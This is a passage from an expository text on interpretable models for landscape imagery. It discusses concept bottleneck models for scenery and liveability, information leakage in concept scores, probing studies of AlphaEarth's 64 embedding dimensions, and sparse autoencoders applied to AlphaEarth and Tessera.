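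The bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. In Koh and colleagues' tests, a jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of bird photos, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and graded arthritis in knee x-rays slightly better than the ordinary network.

### Mountains, water and wires

The scenery models learn from ScenicOrNot, a website where volunteers rate ground-level photographs of Great Britain from 1 to 10. These photographs have no concept labels, so Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, took 33 concepts from SUN Attributes, a collection of labelled photographs. They alternated between the two collections during training and weighted concept errors ten times as heavily as rating errors. The network outputs a coarse map for each concept, and a linear readout combines the maps.

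Hiking, rugged ground, ocean, still water and ice (which includes snow) raised the predicted rating most consistently. Metal, glass, wire, transport and dryness lowered it. Farmland raised it a little in the bottom half of a photo and lowered it in the top third. To check that the borrowed concept names still fitted the British photographs, four people labelled 90 of them. The network's average precision on these labels was 0.50, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another. This suggests the names fit reasonably well, although 90 photographs is a small sample for 33 concepts.

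With a linear readout, swimming counts the same beside a cliff as it does in an indoor pool. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, therefore used 102 concepts and combined them into groups before the readout. The activation of group $i$ is

$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}$$

where $a_j$ is the score of concept $j$ and the exponents in each group add up to 1. If a group gives equal exponents to swimming and climbing, scores of 0.9 and 0.9 yield 0.9, but scores of 0.9 and 0.01 yield only about 0.09. The group is active only when both concepts are present.

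After training, nine groups built from 27 concepts could each shift the rating by more than half a point. Groups related to wilderness mostly raised it, and groups related to man-made things lowered it. Diving and swimming scored higher when they appeared with climbing and natural surroundings. Accuracy stopped improving once the model used five groups per photo, few enough for a person to read through.

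### Scenery from orbit

Levering, Marcos and Tuia moved to Sentinel-2 images in a 2021 study, which is also a chapter of Levering's doctoral thesis, *Landscape quality assessments using deep learning* (2024). They divided Great Britain into squares 1.6 kilometres across and predicted the average rating of the photographs taken in each. The concepts were the five broadest classes of the CORINE land-cover map, and the labels recorded only whether each class was present in a square.

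A single weight per land-cover class would treat a wood beside a motorway like one in the Highlands. The researchers therefore gave each class three sub-scores, called modes. The modes add up to the class's land-cover score, but each has its own weight for scenery. After training, one or two modes remained active in each class.

| Land cover | Lower weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | −0.94 | none |
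| Agriculture | −1.08 | +0.07 |
| Forest and other natural land | −0.17 | +1.39 |
| Wetland | −0.68 | +1.18 |
| Water | +0.11 | +1.19 |

The constant is 4.65, so a square that fully activates the higher modes for natural land and wetland gets 4.65 + 1.39 + 1.18 = 7.22. The contrast between modes comes partly from the three starting weights, which the researchers set to 0.5, 0.01 and −0.5 to encourage it.

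Levering also had to name the modes afterwards, a step the bottleneck was meant to avoid. No label specifies what each mode should detect, so the names came from comparing the modes with CORINE's detailed classes. The higher mode for "forest and other natural land" responded most reliably to bare rock and sparsely vegetated ground.

### Liveability in Dutch cities

In a 2023 study, also included in the thesis, Levering and colleagues predicted the liveability of Dutch neighbourhoods from aerial images. Obadic and colleagues later used the same images for concept vectors. The liveability scores come from the Leefbaarometer, a government project that models residents' satisfaction and house prices. It divides each score into contributions from five domains (population, physical environment, safety, amenities and buildings), which the study used as its concepts. A neighbourhood with poor housing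 already has a negative buildings score, so a faithful readout would give all five domains positive weights. Levering does not report the learned weights.

The table compares each bottleneck with an unconstrained network. Kendall's τ is the share of image pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

| Model | Concepts | τ without bottleneck | τ with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
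| Photographs, 2019 | 33 attributes | 0.640 | 0.607 |
| Photographs, 2020 | 102 attributes, in groups | 0.645 | 0.609 |
| Sentinel-2, one weight per class | 5 land-cover classes | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| Sentinel-2, three modes per class | 5 land-cover classes | 0.452 | 0.456 |
| Dutch liveability | 5 domain scores | 0.484 | 0.521 |

The Sentinel-2 scores are probably too high, both with and without the bottleneck, because the researchers assigned squares to training and testing at random, so many test squares must border training squares. The Dutch test is stricter because it uses four places left out of the training data.

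It also revealed that the images cannot show amenities. The R² for amenities was 0.95 on validation images, some of which overlapped the training images, but 0.55 in the four new places and 0.03 in the village of Beesel. The Leefbaarometer counts cafes, hospitals and schools up to 20 kilometres away, but each image covers only a 500-metre square, so the network has to estimate the score from how urban that square looks. Its amenities score would be better described as a measure of urban appearance.

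### Leakage

The small losses in accuracy are welcome, but they are also a little suspicious. In the Sentinel-2 model, nine active modes did as well as the 2,048 features of an ordinary network. One possible reason is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that the concept itself does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the target as

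$$I(\hat{C}_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The score $\hat{C}_i$ then reveals more about the target $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

Suppose four squares all contain farmland. Two are flat and have a scenery rating of 3, and two are hilly and have a rating of 6. The true farmland label is 1 for all four, so the best guess from the label alone is 4.5 for each. But the network's farmland scores are lower for hilly pasture, at 0.6 for the hilly squares and 0.9 for the flat ones. The readout 12 − 10 × score then predicts all four ratings exactly. Its weight of −10 seems to show that farmland makes a place less scenic, although all four squares contain farmland and differ only in whether they are hilly.

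In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced a similar effect with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true labels were always "no", so the expected accuracy was 50%, but the second network was right 69% of the time. Training was sequential, so the concept scores leaked information even though they had not adapted to the task, which Means a large $\lambda$ does not prevent leakage. The scores leak because a probability also reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no.

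Levering's results probably include a case of leakage, although the thesis does not call it that. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicted scenery from the five true land-cover labels had a typical error of 1.081 rating points, and a forest that used CORINE's detailed classes had an error of 1.061. The three-mode bottleneck had a lower error than both, at 1.038. Levering suggests that the network makes subtle changes to its land-cover scores that help it predict scenery, and counts this as a benefit of learning both tasks together.

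Some of the extra information may still fit the concept names. The label for urban land is the same whether a square contains a village or a whole city, so a score that rises with the built-up area would help to predict scenery and still measure urban land. Researchers could test this by fitting the random forest to the true area of each class. If the bottleneck still predicted scenery better than this model, the remaining advantage would be harder to reconcile with the names.

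### Tests and remedies

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a score that predicts a concept may also encode other information. In the 2020 scenery model, joint training raised τ from 0.468 to 0.609, while precision on the borrowed concepts was almost the same as for a network trained only on them (0.601 against 0.610). The gain in τ could come from leakage or from the network adapting to British photographs.

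One direct test for leakage is to predict each concept from the scores of the others and compare the result with what the true labels allow. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures of this kind, one for leakage about the target and one for leakage between concepts. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 on the first and 0.012 on the second, where 0 means no leakage. Another design scored close to zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only with a check that the prediction depends on the concepts.

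The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In the farmland example, all four scores become 1 and no longer carry information about the hills. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that many yes-or-no concepts together can still encode more than their names suggest. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Another option is independent training, which fits the readout to true labels so that it cannot learn from the leaks. In the bird test, it had an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty during training that removes information irrelevant to its concept from each score.

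Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) say in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that long concept lists and linear readouts make leakage worse. If the true relationship is curved, a linear readout can approximate it by giving weight to irrelevant concepts that correlate with the relevant ones. Their method keeps only a few concepts per class and fits a curve to each, and they have adapted it to detect objects in overhead images.

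### Industrial sites without a trained readout

*Aperture* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) describes a system that classifies satellite images without any training. It covers six kinds of industrial site, such as coal power stations and oil refineries, in India, China and the United States. One language model writes a list of visible parts for each kind of site. Another, which accepts images, answers whether each part is visible, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the concept score. For small parts such as chimneys, the system also zooms in, choosing one quarter of the image at each step. The score for each kind of site is the plain average of its concept scores.

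On 800 images, the system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, averaged 80.2% across classes. The same language model reached 70.4% when given only the class names. A readout trained on concept scores reached 84.5% in the countries it was trained on but 68.2% in a new one. The drop could come from leakage, since a trained readout can use any information the scores carry in its training countries, or from ordinary overfitting.

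A fixed average can't exploit leaks this way, although the score for "chimney" might still rise just because a site looks like a power station. Mondal and colleagues tested the system by digitally erasing three typical parts, one after another, from 90 images. Erasing one part lowered the score of the correct class by 0.04 on average, hardly more than the 0.03 for the version with class names only. Erasing all three lowered it by 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the class-name version. For iron and steel works the drop was only 0.06. These are changes in the class score, so they don't show whether the chimney score fell when the chimney was erased.

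### Missing concepts

A bottleneck model cannot properly represent anything missing from its list of concepts. The 2019 scenery model underrated a vintage tram because its concepts included "transport" but nothing for charm, and it overrated a landfill site with mountains behind it. The unconstrained network did better on both. In 2020, Marcos and colleagues gave a similar explanation for a rugged scene with graffiti that the model overrated. Missing concepts are unlikely to fully explain that error, because the unconstrained network also overrated the photo, predicting 6.65 when the true rating was 2.11.

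A missing concept can also distort a model's scores for the other concepts without causing any errors, which makes the gap harder to notice than when a model rates a landfill as beautiful. Mahinpei and colleagues made data in which the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, then jointly trained a model with only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because both scores had absorbed information about the third. Adding an extra, unnamed score did not solve the problem, because it did not consistently pick up the missing concept.

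*Concept Discovery for The Interpretation of Landscape Scenicness* (Arendsen, Marcos and Tuia, 2020) describes a way to find candidates for the list. It uses concept vectors in a network's features to study what affects the perceived beauty of British landscapes. It then aligns the network's features with word embeddings, in which words with related meanings lie close together, so that any word in a dictionary becomes a possible concept. If "waterfall" mattered, for example, the nearby word "gorge" might be worth trying. The method needs no new labelled images, but a person still has to check that a suggested word matches something in the photographs.

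Adding a concept is much easier when a language model does the scoring. Mondal and colleagues added descriptions of a cleaner type of brick kiln to their system's list, and its average score for recognising conversions at 100 sites rose from 0.34 to 0.73 without retraining.

### What the weights do not mean

Even with a complete list and no leakage, a weight describes the model, not the effect of changing the landscape. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

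In Levering's scenery model, the lower weight for agriculture is −1.08 and the higher weight for wetland is +1.18. Turning a field in eastern England into wetland wouldn't necessarily add the difference of 2.26 points, because the higher wetland mode responds mainly to upland bogs and Scottish lochs, where mountains probably account for much of the rating. Flat coastal wetlands activate the lower wetland mode, which has a weight of −0.68. The negative weight for agriculture also doesn't show that people dislike farmland. Levering notes that it doesn't fit survey evidence that the British public enjoys the countryside for its beauty.

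Such readings can affect policy. The first version of the Leefbaarometer included residents' ethnicity without accounting for confounding factors, which critics warned could create false stereotypes. According to Levering, that version was already being used to justify policy decisions. The second version adjusted ethnicity for income, and the third replaced the population domain with one for social cohesion.

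## What the 64 dimensions of AlphaEarth record

AlphaEarth gives its users 64 numbers, labelled A00 to A63, and anyone who wants names for them has to find them afterwards, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck start with the names. Ma and colleagues used random forests to predict crop yields from these dimensions, and measured a dimension's importance by how much the forest's error fell wherever it split the data on that dimension. They could not explain why A05 mattered so much for corn. The most important dimensions for soybeans were very different from those for corn, although models built on conventional satellite and weather data relied on much the same inputs for both crops.

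Several other groups have tried to match the dimensions to measured properties of the land. They can predict temperature, elevation and greenness very accurately from a full embedding, but this is weaker evidence about what a single dimension, such as A05, records than it seems.

### How AlphaEarth produces an embedding

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with about 480 million weights, trained on three billion images and other gridded records of about five million sites, each 1.28 kilometres across. To describe a year, the model takes in the available optical, thermal and radar images of a place and outputs a vector of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1, for every 10-metre pixel. Google publishes these vectors, called embeddings, as one layer per year, starting with 2017.

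AlphaEarth was trained to make embeddings from which other measurements could be rebuilt. For each data source, the training program picks a date, adds a little noise to the embedding and passes it to a small decoder network, along with the date and details such as the sensor's viewing angle. The program then penalises the difference between the decoder's output and the real measurement. Many of these measurements are data that the model never receives as input.

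| Data | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 and Landsat images (Landsat includes a thermal band) | yes | yes |
| Sentinel-1 radar | yes | yes |
| PALSAR-2 radar, which penetrates vegetation further | no | yes |
| Elevation | no | yes |
| Laser measurements of vegetation height | no | yes |
| Monthly rainfall, air temperature, dew point and air pressure | no | yes |
| Satellite gravity data, which reflect stored water | no | yes |
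| US land-cover map | no | yes |
| Wikipedia articles and species records | no | yes, by matching |

The full training error is

$$\ell = \frac{a}{M}\sum_{i} w_i f_i(y_i, y_i') + b\sum_i |u_i\cdot u_i'| + c\,\frac{1-u\cdot u_s}{2} + d\,f_{\text{CLIP}}(u,u_t).$$

The term weighted by $a$ is the reconstruction error, which compares each measurement $y_i$ with its reconstruction $y_i'$. The $b$ term compares the embeddings of different places and spreads them out. The $c$ term trains the model to give nearly the same embedding, $u_s$, when some of the images are missing. The $d$ term pulls the embedding towards $u_t$, the embedding of a text about the same place.

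This formula does not assign a meaning to any axis. The $b$, $c$ and $d$ terms depend on dot products, which rotation does not change. The decoder's first layer can undo any rotation, and the added noise is symmetric around the embedding. Details of the training procedure might still favour some axes, but a second training run could produce equally good embeddings in which A05 follows something else. Outsiders cannot test this because Google has released the embeddings but not the model.

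### From rank correlations to random forests

The simplest way to look for a name is to compare one dimension with one measured variable. Spearman's rank correlation does this using only the order of the values. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of place $i$, and there are $n$ places with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five places have the values −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in some dimension, and their annual rainfall is 300, 250, 600, 900 and 2,000 millimetres. Only the two driest places are out of order, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because ρ uses only ranks, the very wet place doesn't have the extra influence it would have in an ordinary correlation.

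A dimension can correlate fairly strongly with one variable even when half of its variance comes from another. Suppose rainfall $R$ and temperature $T$ are independent and have equal variance, and that two dimensions equal $(R+T)/\sqrt2$ and $(R-T)/\sqrt2$. Each has a correlation of about 0.7 with rainfall and an equally strong one with temperature. The sum of the two dimensions, divided by $\sqrt2$, is exactly the rainfall. A probe that uses both would therefore predict rainfall perfectly, with an R² of 1, although neither dimension represents rainfall alone.

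Researchers therefore also fit probes to all 64 dimensions together. Ridge regression, which Jean and colleagues used to estimate wealth, predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the dimensions. A random forest sorts places by thresholds such as "A57 above 0.1", so it can capture curved relationships and combinations of dimensions that a weighted sum misses. If ridge regression does as well as the forest, the variable lies roughly along one direction of the embedding space. If only the forest succeeds, the embedding contains the information, but in a form too complex for a weighted sum to capture.

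Researchers can test how much a random forest relies on a dimension by shuffling that dimension's values among the places and recording how far the accuracy falls. This measure, called permutation importance, underrates dimensions that duplicate each other, just as occlusion misses duplicate objects in an image.

### Twenty-six variables across the United States

*Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (Rahman, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It compares 12.1 million embeddings of the contiguous United States from 2017 to 2023 with 26 variables covering climate, vegetation, water, soil, terrain and settlement. Rahman used rank correlations, random forests and a transformer that predicts all 26 variables at once.

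Thirty-four of the 64 dimensions had a correlation stronger than 0.5 with at least one variable, and six had one stronger than 0.7. With all 64 dimensions, the random forests reached an R² above 0.90 for 12 variables and the transformer did so for 14. Comparing the variables with AlphaEarth's training data changes the interpretation of some of the random-forest results.

| Variable | R², random forest | Link to AlphaEarth's training |
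|---|---|---|
| Dew point | 0.97 | target |
| Mean air temperature | 0.97 | target |
| Elevation | 0.96 | target |
| Daytime surface temperature | 0.96 | Landsat's thermal band is an input |
| NDVI | 0.94 | follows from the red and near-infrared inputs |
| Annual rainfall | 0.83 | target |
| Soil moisture | 0.80 | indirect, through the gravity data |
| Night-time lights | 0.58 | none |
| Population density | 0.56 | none |
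| Direction a slope faces | 0.30 | follows from elevation |
| Upstream drainage area | 0.15 | follows from elevation |

The near-perfect scores for dew point, air temperature and elevation confirm that the training worked. They are unsurprising, since Brown and colleagues penalised the model whenever a decoder could not rebuild those quantities. The results for settlement are much weaker, but they are more informative about what else the embeddings contain.

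Single dimensions are harder to interpret. A57 has a correlation of 0.78 with annual rainfall, which Rahman takes as its main association. But its correlations with leaf area (0.76), dew point (0.74) and elevation (−0.70) are too similar in strength to justify the label "rainfall" over "leafy lowland". A40 has a correlation of 0.78 with daytime surface temperature and −0.78 with the organic carbon in soil. Rahman attributes this to organic matter decomposing faster where it is warm. That may be right, but if the two vary together, we cannot tell from the data which one A40 follows. This fits Benson and colleagues' finding that the typical dimension matches 12 of 20 land-cover groups.

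Rahman also checked whether the methods agree on each dimension's main variable. Rank correlation and random forests picked the same variable for 11 of the 64 dimensions, while random choices would have matched for two or three. Those 11, which include A57 for rainfall and A26 for tree cover, are the best candidates for names. All three methods did not agree on any dimension, although Rahman writes in the abstract that the strongest relationships "converge across all three analytical methods".

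Rahman then turned the correlations into a dictionary for 34 dimensions and gave it to a language model that answers questions about places. The system treats a high value in A57, for example, as a sign of a wet climate. Other language models graded the answers at 3.74 out of 5 on average. Their instructions for judging scientific accuracy included checking the answers against the dictionary, so the grades don't test whether the dictionary is right.

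### Why two-degree blocks are too small

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, so nearly every test point has training points a few kilometres away, and often the same spot in another year. To prevent this, Rahman divided the country into blocks of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude and held out whole blocks. The transformer's R² fell by only 0.017 on average, with a drop of 0.002 for elevation and the largest drop, 0.083, for runoff. Rahman concludes that the embeddings hold physical structure and that the probes' accuracy did not come from nearby training points.

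The test does rule out success that depends only on similarity between adjacent fields. But at 40° north a two-degree block measures about 222 kilometres from north to south and 170 from east to west, so even its centre is only 85 kilometres from the nearest block, which is usually in the training set. Benson and colleagues put the correlation length of the median AlphaEarth dimension at 1,240 kilometres. If the correlation decays exponentially, points 85 kilometres apart still have a correlation of 0.93. For most dimensions, the held-out data are therefore still very similar to the training data.

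Dimensions that vary this slowly across the map tend to correlate with climate whatever they encode. For example, much of the American interior has square fields because the government surveyed it on a grid, while fields in the older eastern states are more irregular. The east is also wetter than most of the west. A dimension that recorded only the squareness of fields could therefore have a substantial negative correlation with rainfall. A researcher could mistake it for a measure of rainfall, and testing on held-out two-degree blocks would not reveal the mistake.

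Even 12.1 million embeddings give little protection against chance correlations. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometres, enough for roughly five squares 1,240 kilometres wide, so for the broadest patterns the dataset may amount to only about five independent observations. With five, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test. Rahman's strongest correlations are 0.78, picked from 1,664 pairs. Five is a crude estimate, because the dimensions also contain finer variation and some have shorter correlation lengths, but the true number is certainly far below 12.1 million. Each dimension's correlations hardly changed between years, with an average similarity of 0.963, but this adds little evidence because the country's broad geography was the same in all seven years.

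A stricter test leaves a much larger area, or a whole continent, out of the training data. The outcome can then be quite different. Ma and colleagues' corn yield models failed when they were moved from the eastern to the western Corn Belt, although yield is harder to predict than temperature.

A test within one French region also produced a larger drop than Rahman's blocks did. In *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings*, Hamoudzadeh, Belloni and Ravanelli (2026) trained two convolutional networks to estimate surface height from AlphaEarth embeddings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine. They used about 70% of an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres for training and validation, and the other 30%, a single block, for testing. Both networks had an R² of 0.97 in training, but 0.84 and 0.78 in the test area. The researchers attribute the drop to a different mix of heights in the test area. Part of it is probably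 ordinary overfitting, since the 0.97 was measured on the training data. Still, continental gradients help little in such a small area, so this test depends more on local detail than Rahman's does.

### Controls for a smooth map

A flexible probe with 64 inputs can also fit a variable that the embedding doesn't encode. To measure how much the probe can fit by itself, researchers use a control task. They replace the real variable with a fake one that the embedding has no reason to contain, then fit the same probe in the same way.

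Belinkov's scrambled-label check needs changing for maps. Shuffling rainfall values among places at random removes any spatial pattern, so any probe will score about zero on new places and the real score will look impressive by comparison. A fair control map has to be as smooth as the real one. One could make it by flipping the rainfall map from east to west, or by generating random surfaces with the same correlation length. If a probe reached an R² of 0.80 on the flipped map, a score of 0.92 on the real one would be much less impressive. Flipped rainfall might still correlate with real geography, so several different controls are better than one. Rahman reports no such control.

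Researchers can also test how well the variable can be predicted without the embedding. Brown and colleagues did this in their own evaluation, using alternatives that included coordinates alone and coordinates with elevation. For surface emissivity, a measure of how efficiently the ground gives off heat, AlphaEarth had an R² of 0.72. Coordinates, with or without elevation, did not exceed 0.5, so location alone doesn't account for AlphaEarth's score. But MOSAIKS, which uses untrained filters, reached 0.69, so little of AlphaEarth's score can be credited to its training. For evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air) in the western United States, AlphaEarth reached 0.58 and no alternative exceeded 0.2. That gap is much better evidence that AlphaEarth's training added something useful.

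### The same question on Moroccan farmland

El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, worked in six farming zones of Morocco, where field teams had surveyed 10,383 plots. They took 34 variables from Sentinel and Landsat, such as reflectance in single bands, vegetation indices and radar echoes, each with 36 monthly values. They summarised each series with eight statistics, including the mean, range and timing of the peak, which gave 272 targets for rank correlation, ridge regression and random forests.

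The strongest correlations are similar in size to Rahman's. A49 has a correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with NDVI, A38 one of −0.72 with a vegetation moisture index, and A25 one of 0.71 with a radar signal that responds to plant structure. In the United States, however, Rahman associates greenness with A48, which has a correlation of 0.71 with NDVI. Both results can be right, because several dimensions can track greenness in both countries, but dictionaries compiled in the two countries would list different dimensions for greenness.

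El Moussaoui and colleagues treat the correlations they found as "statistical associations rather than direct physical semantics", because one dimension may reflect several properties that vary together. They add that predicting a property well from all 64 numbers does not imply that any one of them has a single physical meaning. Their targets also come from the same satellites that supply AlphaEarth's inputs, so the probes test how much of the input the 64 numbers preserve, not whether the model has inferred anything the satellites did not measure.

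They mapped land cover across about 1,000 square kilometres by training the same classifier once on embeddings and once on surface reflectance. The overall accuracies were similar, at 0.85 and 0.86 respectively, but the map made from embeddings showed trees on 29.8% of the land, while the other showed them on 14.6%. The embeddings led the classifier to very different predictions about trees away from the labelled plots, which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

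### Directions that turn

Even if no single dimension records rainfall, a direction in the embedding space might. Rahman and two colleagues tested this in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*. They fitted ridge probes for six properties, including rainfall, temperature and NDVI, at three scales: the whole country, five large regions, and the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places. The direction fitted for a property differed substantially from one part of the embedding space to another. Some of this variation must be estimation error, since a local probe has 64 weights and only 100 examples, but that explanation is much weaker for the large regions.

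They also compared the main axis of variation around each of 10,000 places with the main axis for the whole country. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.17 on average, where 1 means the same axis. The paper gives 0.125 as the value for random directions, although its formula, $\sqrt{2/(64\pi)}$, gives 0.10. Either way, the local and national axes have little in common, so a dictionary based on national patterns may describe local differences badly.

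The team then tried using the directions to find, for example, a wetter version of a place. They moved the place's embedding along the rainfall direction and looked up the real place with the closest embedding. If rainfall had one fixed direction, the new place should have been wetter and otherwise similar. The results were imprecise, whether the direction came from a ridge probe or from the local principal component that best matched the property. Looking up places with similar embeddings, without moving along a direction, worked much better. The places it found were mostly alike in their physical properties, so the embedding as a whole describes a place well even where a step along one direction has no reliable meaning.

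### Specialists and generalists

Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, related the dimensions to land cover instead of climate. They ran more than 130,000 small experiments around the world. In each, a program chose one of the 11 classes in WorldCover, a global European Space Agency map, and a rectangle of land containing that class. The program used three quarters of the sampled pixels to train a tree-based model to separate the class from everything else, and tested the model on the rest. It then ranked the 64 dimensions by importance and retrained the model using only the top one, then the top two, and so on up to the top 30.

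Each class needed only 2 to 12 dimensions, depending on the class, to reach 98% of the performance achieved with all 64. The team regards the missing 2% as smaller than the uncertainty in WorldCover. They then counted how many classes needed each dimension. They call dimensions tied to particular classes "specialists" and those shared by many classes "generalists", which they grade as low, middle or high.

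This is good news for anyone who wants to store or process less data. As a guide to meaning it is weaker, partly because the ranking starts afresh in every rectangle. "Two dimensions are enough" can then refer to a different two in each place. The published excerpt of the results, which covers five dimensions, suggests that this happens. For open water, one dimension was among the top two in 14% of experiments, another in 10% and another in 7%. The average for all dimensions has to be 2 in 64, or about 3%, so these are clear preferences, but no fixed pair can have identified water everywhere. (The team numbers the dimensions from 1 to 64, so its A04 is presumably Google's A03.)

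The small number of dimensions is also less surprising than it looks. Rahman and colleagues calculated the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. If all 64 components varied equally it would be 64, and if only one varied it would be 1. For AlphaEarth in the United States it is 13.3, and the estimates of intrinsic dimension are lower still. Within one small rectangle, a dozen dimensions may carry most of the information in all 64, whichever dozen one picks.

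Two controls would test whether the specialist dimensions are real. The first replaces the top-ranked dimensions with the same number chosen at random. The second, which Zhou and colleagues applied to AlexNet, rotates the whole embedding space at random and repeats the experiments. Any set of 64 axes will include some that happen to lie closer to "snow" than others. If rotated axes produced just as many specialists, the categories would reflect how land cover is spread through the space, rather than anything special about A00 to A63. This outcome is quite possible because rotating the space does not change AlphaEarth's training error.

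WorldCover was not among AlphaEarth's training targets, which the team rightly counts as an advantage. But the training and test pixels come from the same rectangle, often from the same forest or lake, so the experiments do not show that a specialist dimension found in one region would identify the same class in another.

### A name for A05

Even if a dictionary listed A05 as following summer temperature, that would not explain its importance for predicting corn yield. A05 might be an equal blend of temperature and soil drainage, and corn yield in the region might depend only on drainage. A05 would then have a correlation of 0.7 with temperature but improve the yield model only through its drainage component. To check, a researcher could add measured temperature to the model's inputs. If A05 stayed at the top of the ranking, temperature would be an unlikely explanation for its importance.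 The researcher could also test this by comparing counties with similar summers.

Rahman's correlations also may not apply to the data Ma and colleagues used. Rahman's include deserts, mountains and forests, while Ma and colleagues kept only cropland pixels of the crop they were studying and averaged them over each county. A dimension that separates Nevada from Louisiana may track something different among Iowa cornfields.

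Random forests trained on field records of corn yield had an R² of 0.43 with AlphaEarth's features and 0.45 with conventional inputs. When Ma and colleagues trained them on county averages and applied them to single fields, R² fell to 0.24 with AlphaEarth's features and 0.37 with conventional inputs. They suspect that averaging embeddings over a county removes the details that matter within a field. A05 may also mainly separate one part of the Corn Belt from another, in which case it would explain little of the difference in yield between neighbouring fields.

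Unlike a correlation, the importance score shows that one forest used A05, but that forest might have estimated yields just as well without it. The redundancy that Benavides-Martínez and colleagues found suggests that if the researchers deleted A05 and retrained the forest, other dimensions might supply the same information. In that case, the information behind the yield estimates would be spread over several dimensions, and it would be wrong to name A05 alone. Any proposed name should also help explain why the corn models failed in the western Corn Belt. For example, the named property might vary there in a way not seen in the eastern counties.

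## Splitting AlphaEarth and Tessera into sparse features

If several dimensions share the information behind a corn-yield estimate, naming each dimension will not explain the estimate. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder, the method that picked out the Dixie Fire in the first section, hoping that each of its directions will represent one concept. Two teams applied the method to AlphaEarth and Tessera in the autumn of 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Young and Keshav found directions for fire, forest clearing and corn. Benson and colleagues found that most directions match nothing on published maps and that random directions score about as well.

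### How Tessera describes a pixel

*TESSERA* (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that processes one 10-metre pixel at a time, whereas AlphaEarth also uses the surrounding area. The input is a year of Sentinel-2 reflectances and Sentinel-1 radar echoes for that pixel, excluding cloudy dates. A small transformer for each sensor processes 40 observations, and another network merges the results into 128 numbers. The model has about 46 million weights, a tenth as many as AlphaEarth.

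During training, the program picks two random sets of dates from the same pixel's year and pushes the two resulting descriptions to agree. A model could achieve that by giving every pixel the same description. The main part of the training error, known as the Barlow Twins loss, therefore has a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch of pixels, between number $i$ from one set of dates and number $j$ from the other. The first term is zero when each number correlates perfectly with its counterpart, and the second is zero when different numbers are uncorrelated. The loss applies to 16,384 numbers that a temporary extra network computes from the 128 dimensions, so it decorrelates those dimensions only indirectly. Like AlphaEarth's decoders, the extra network could undo any rotation of the dimensions,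 so the loss does not tie concepts to individual dimensions.

Jaffer and colleagues released Tessera's weights as well as its embeddings, so outsiders can run the model on new input, which they cannot do with AlphaEarth.

### Rewriting an embedding with a few directions

Young and Keshav used a TopK sparse autoencoder. For an embedding $x$ it computes

$$f = \text{TopK}_k\big(\text{ReLU}(W_e(x-b)+b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b.$$

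The first half, the encoder, computes one score for each of 1,024 directions. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK does the same to all but the $k$ largest, here 16. The 1,024 resulting values, nearly all of them zero, are the sparse features. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each sparse feature by its direction (a column of $W_d$) and adds the results to rebuild the embedding. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, over many pixels, without labels or reference maps. Researchers call the learned set of directions a dictionary.

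The earlier example of superposition had three concepts (runways, salt pans and orchards) at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions. An autoencoder with those three directions as its dictionary and $k = 1$ would score the salt-pan embedding (−0.5, 0.87) at −0.5, 1 and −0.5. It would keep only the 1, multiply it by the salt-pan direction and recover the embedding exactly. If the dictionary's directions lay halfway between the concepts, the best one would recover only half of the embedding's length. The limit on active features therefore favours directions that match the concepts, provided each patch contains only a few of them. Rotating the embedding makes no difference, because the dictionary can rotate with it.

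Benson and colleagues compared three other designs. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary from pixel to pixel around a chosen average. Matryoshka also requires the first fifth of the directions to be able to rebuild the embedding on their own, which encourages a few general concepts. The third design replaces the fixed number of active features with a penalty on large activations.

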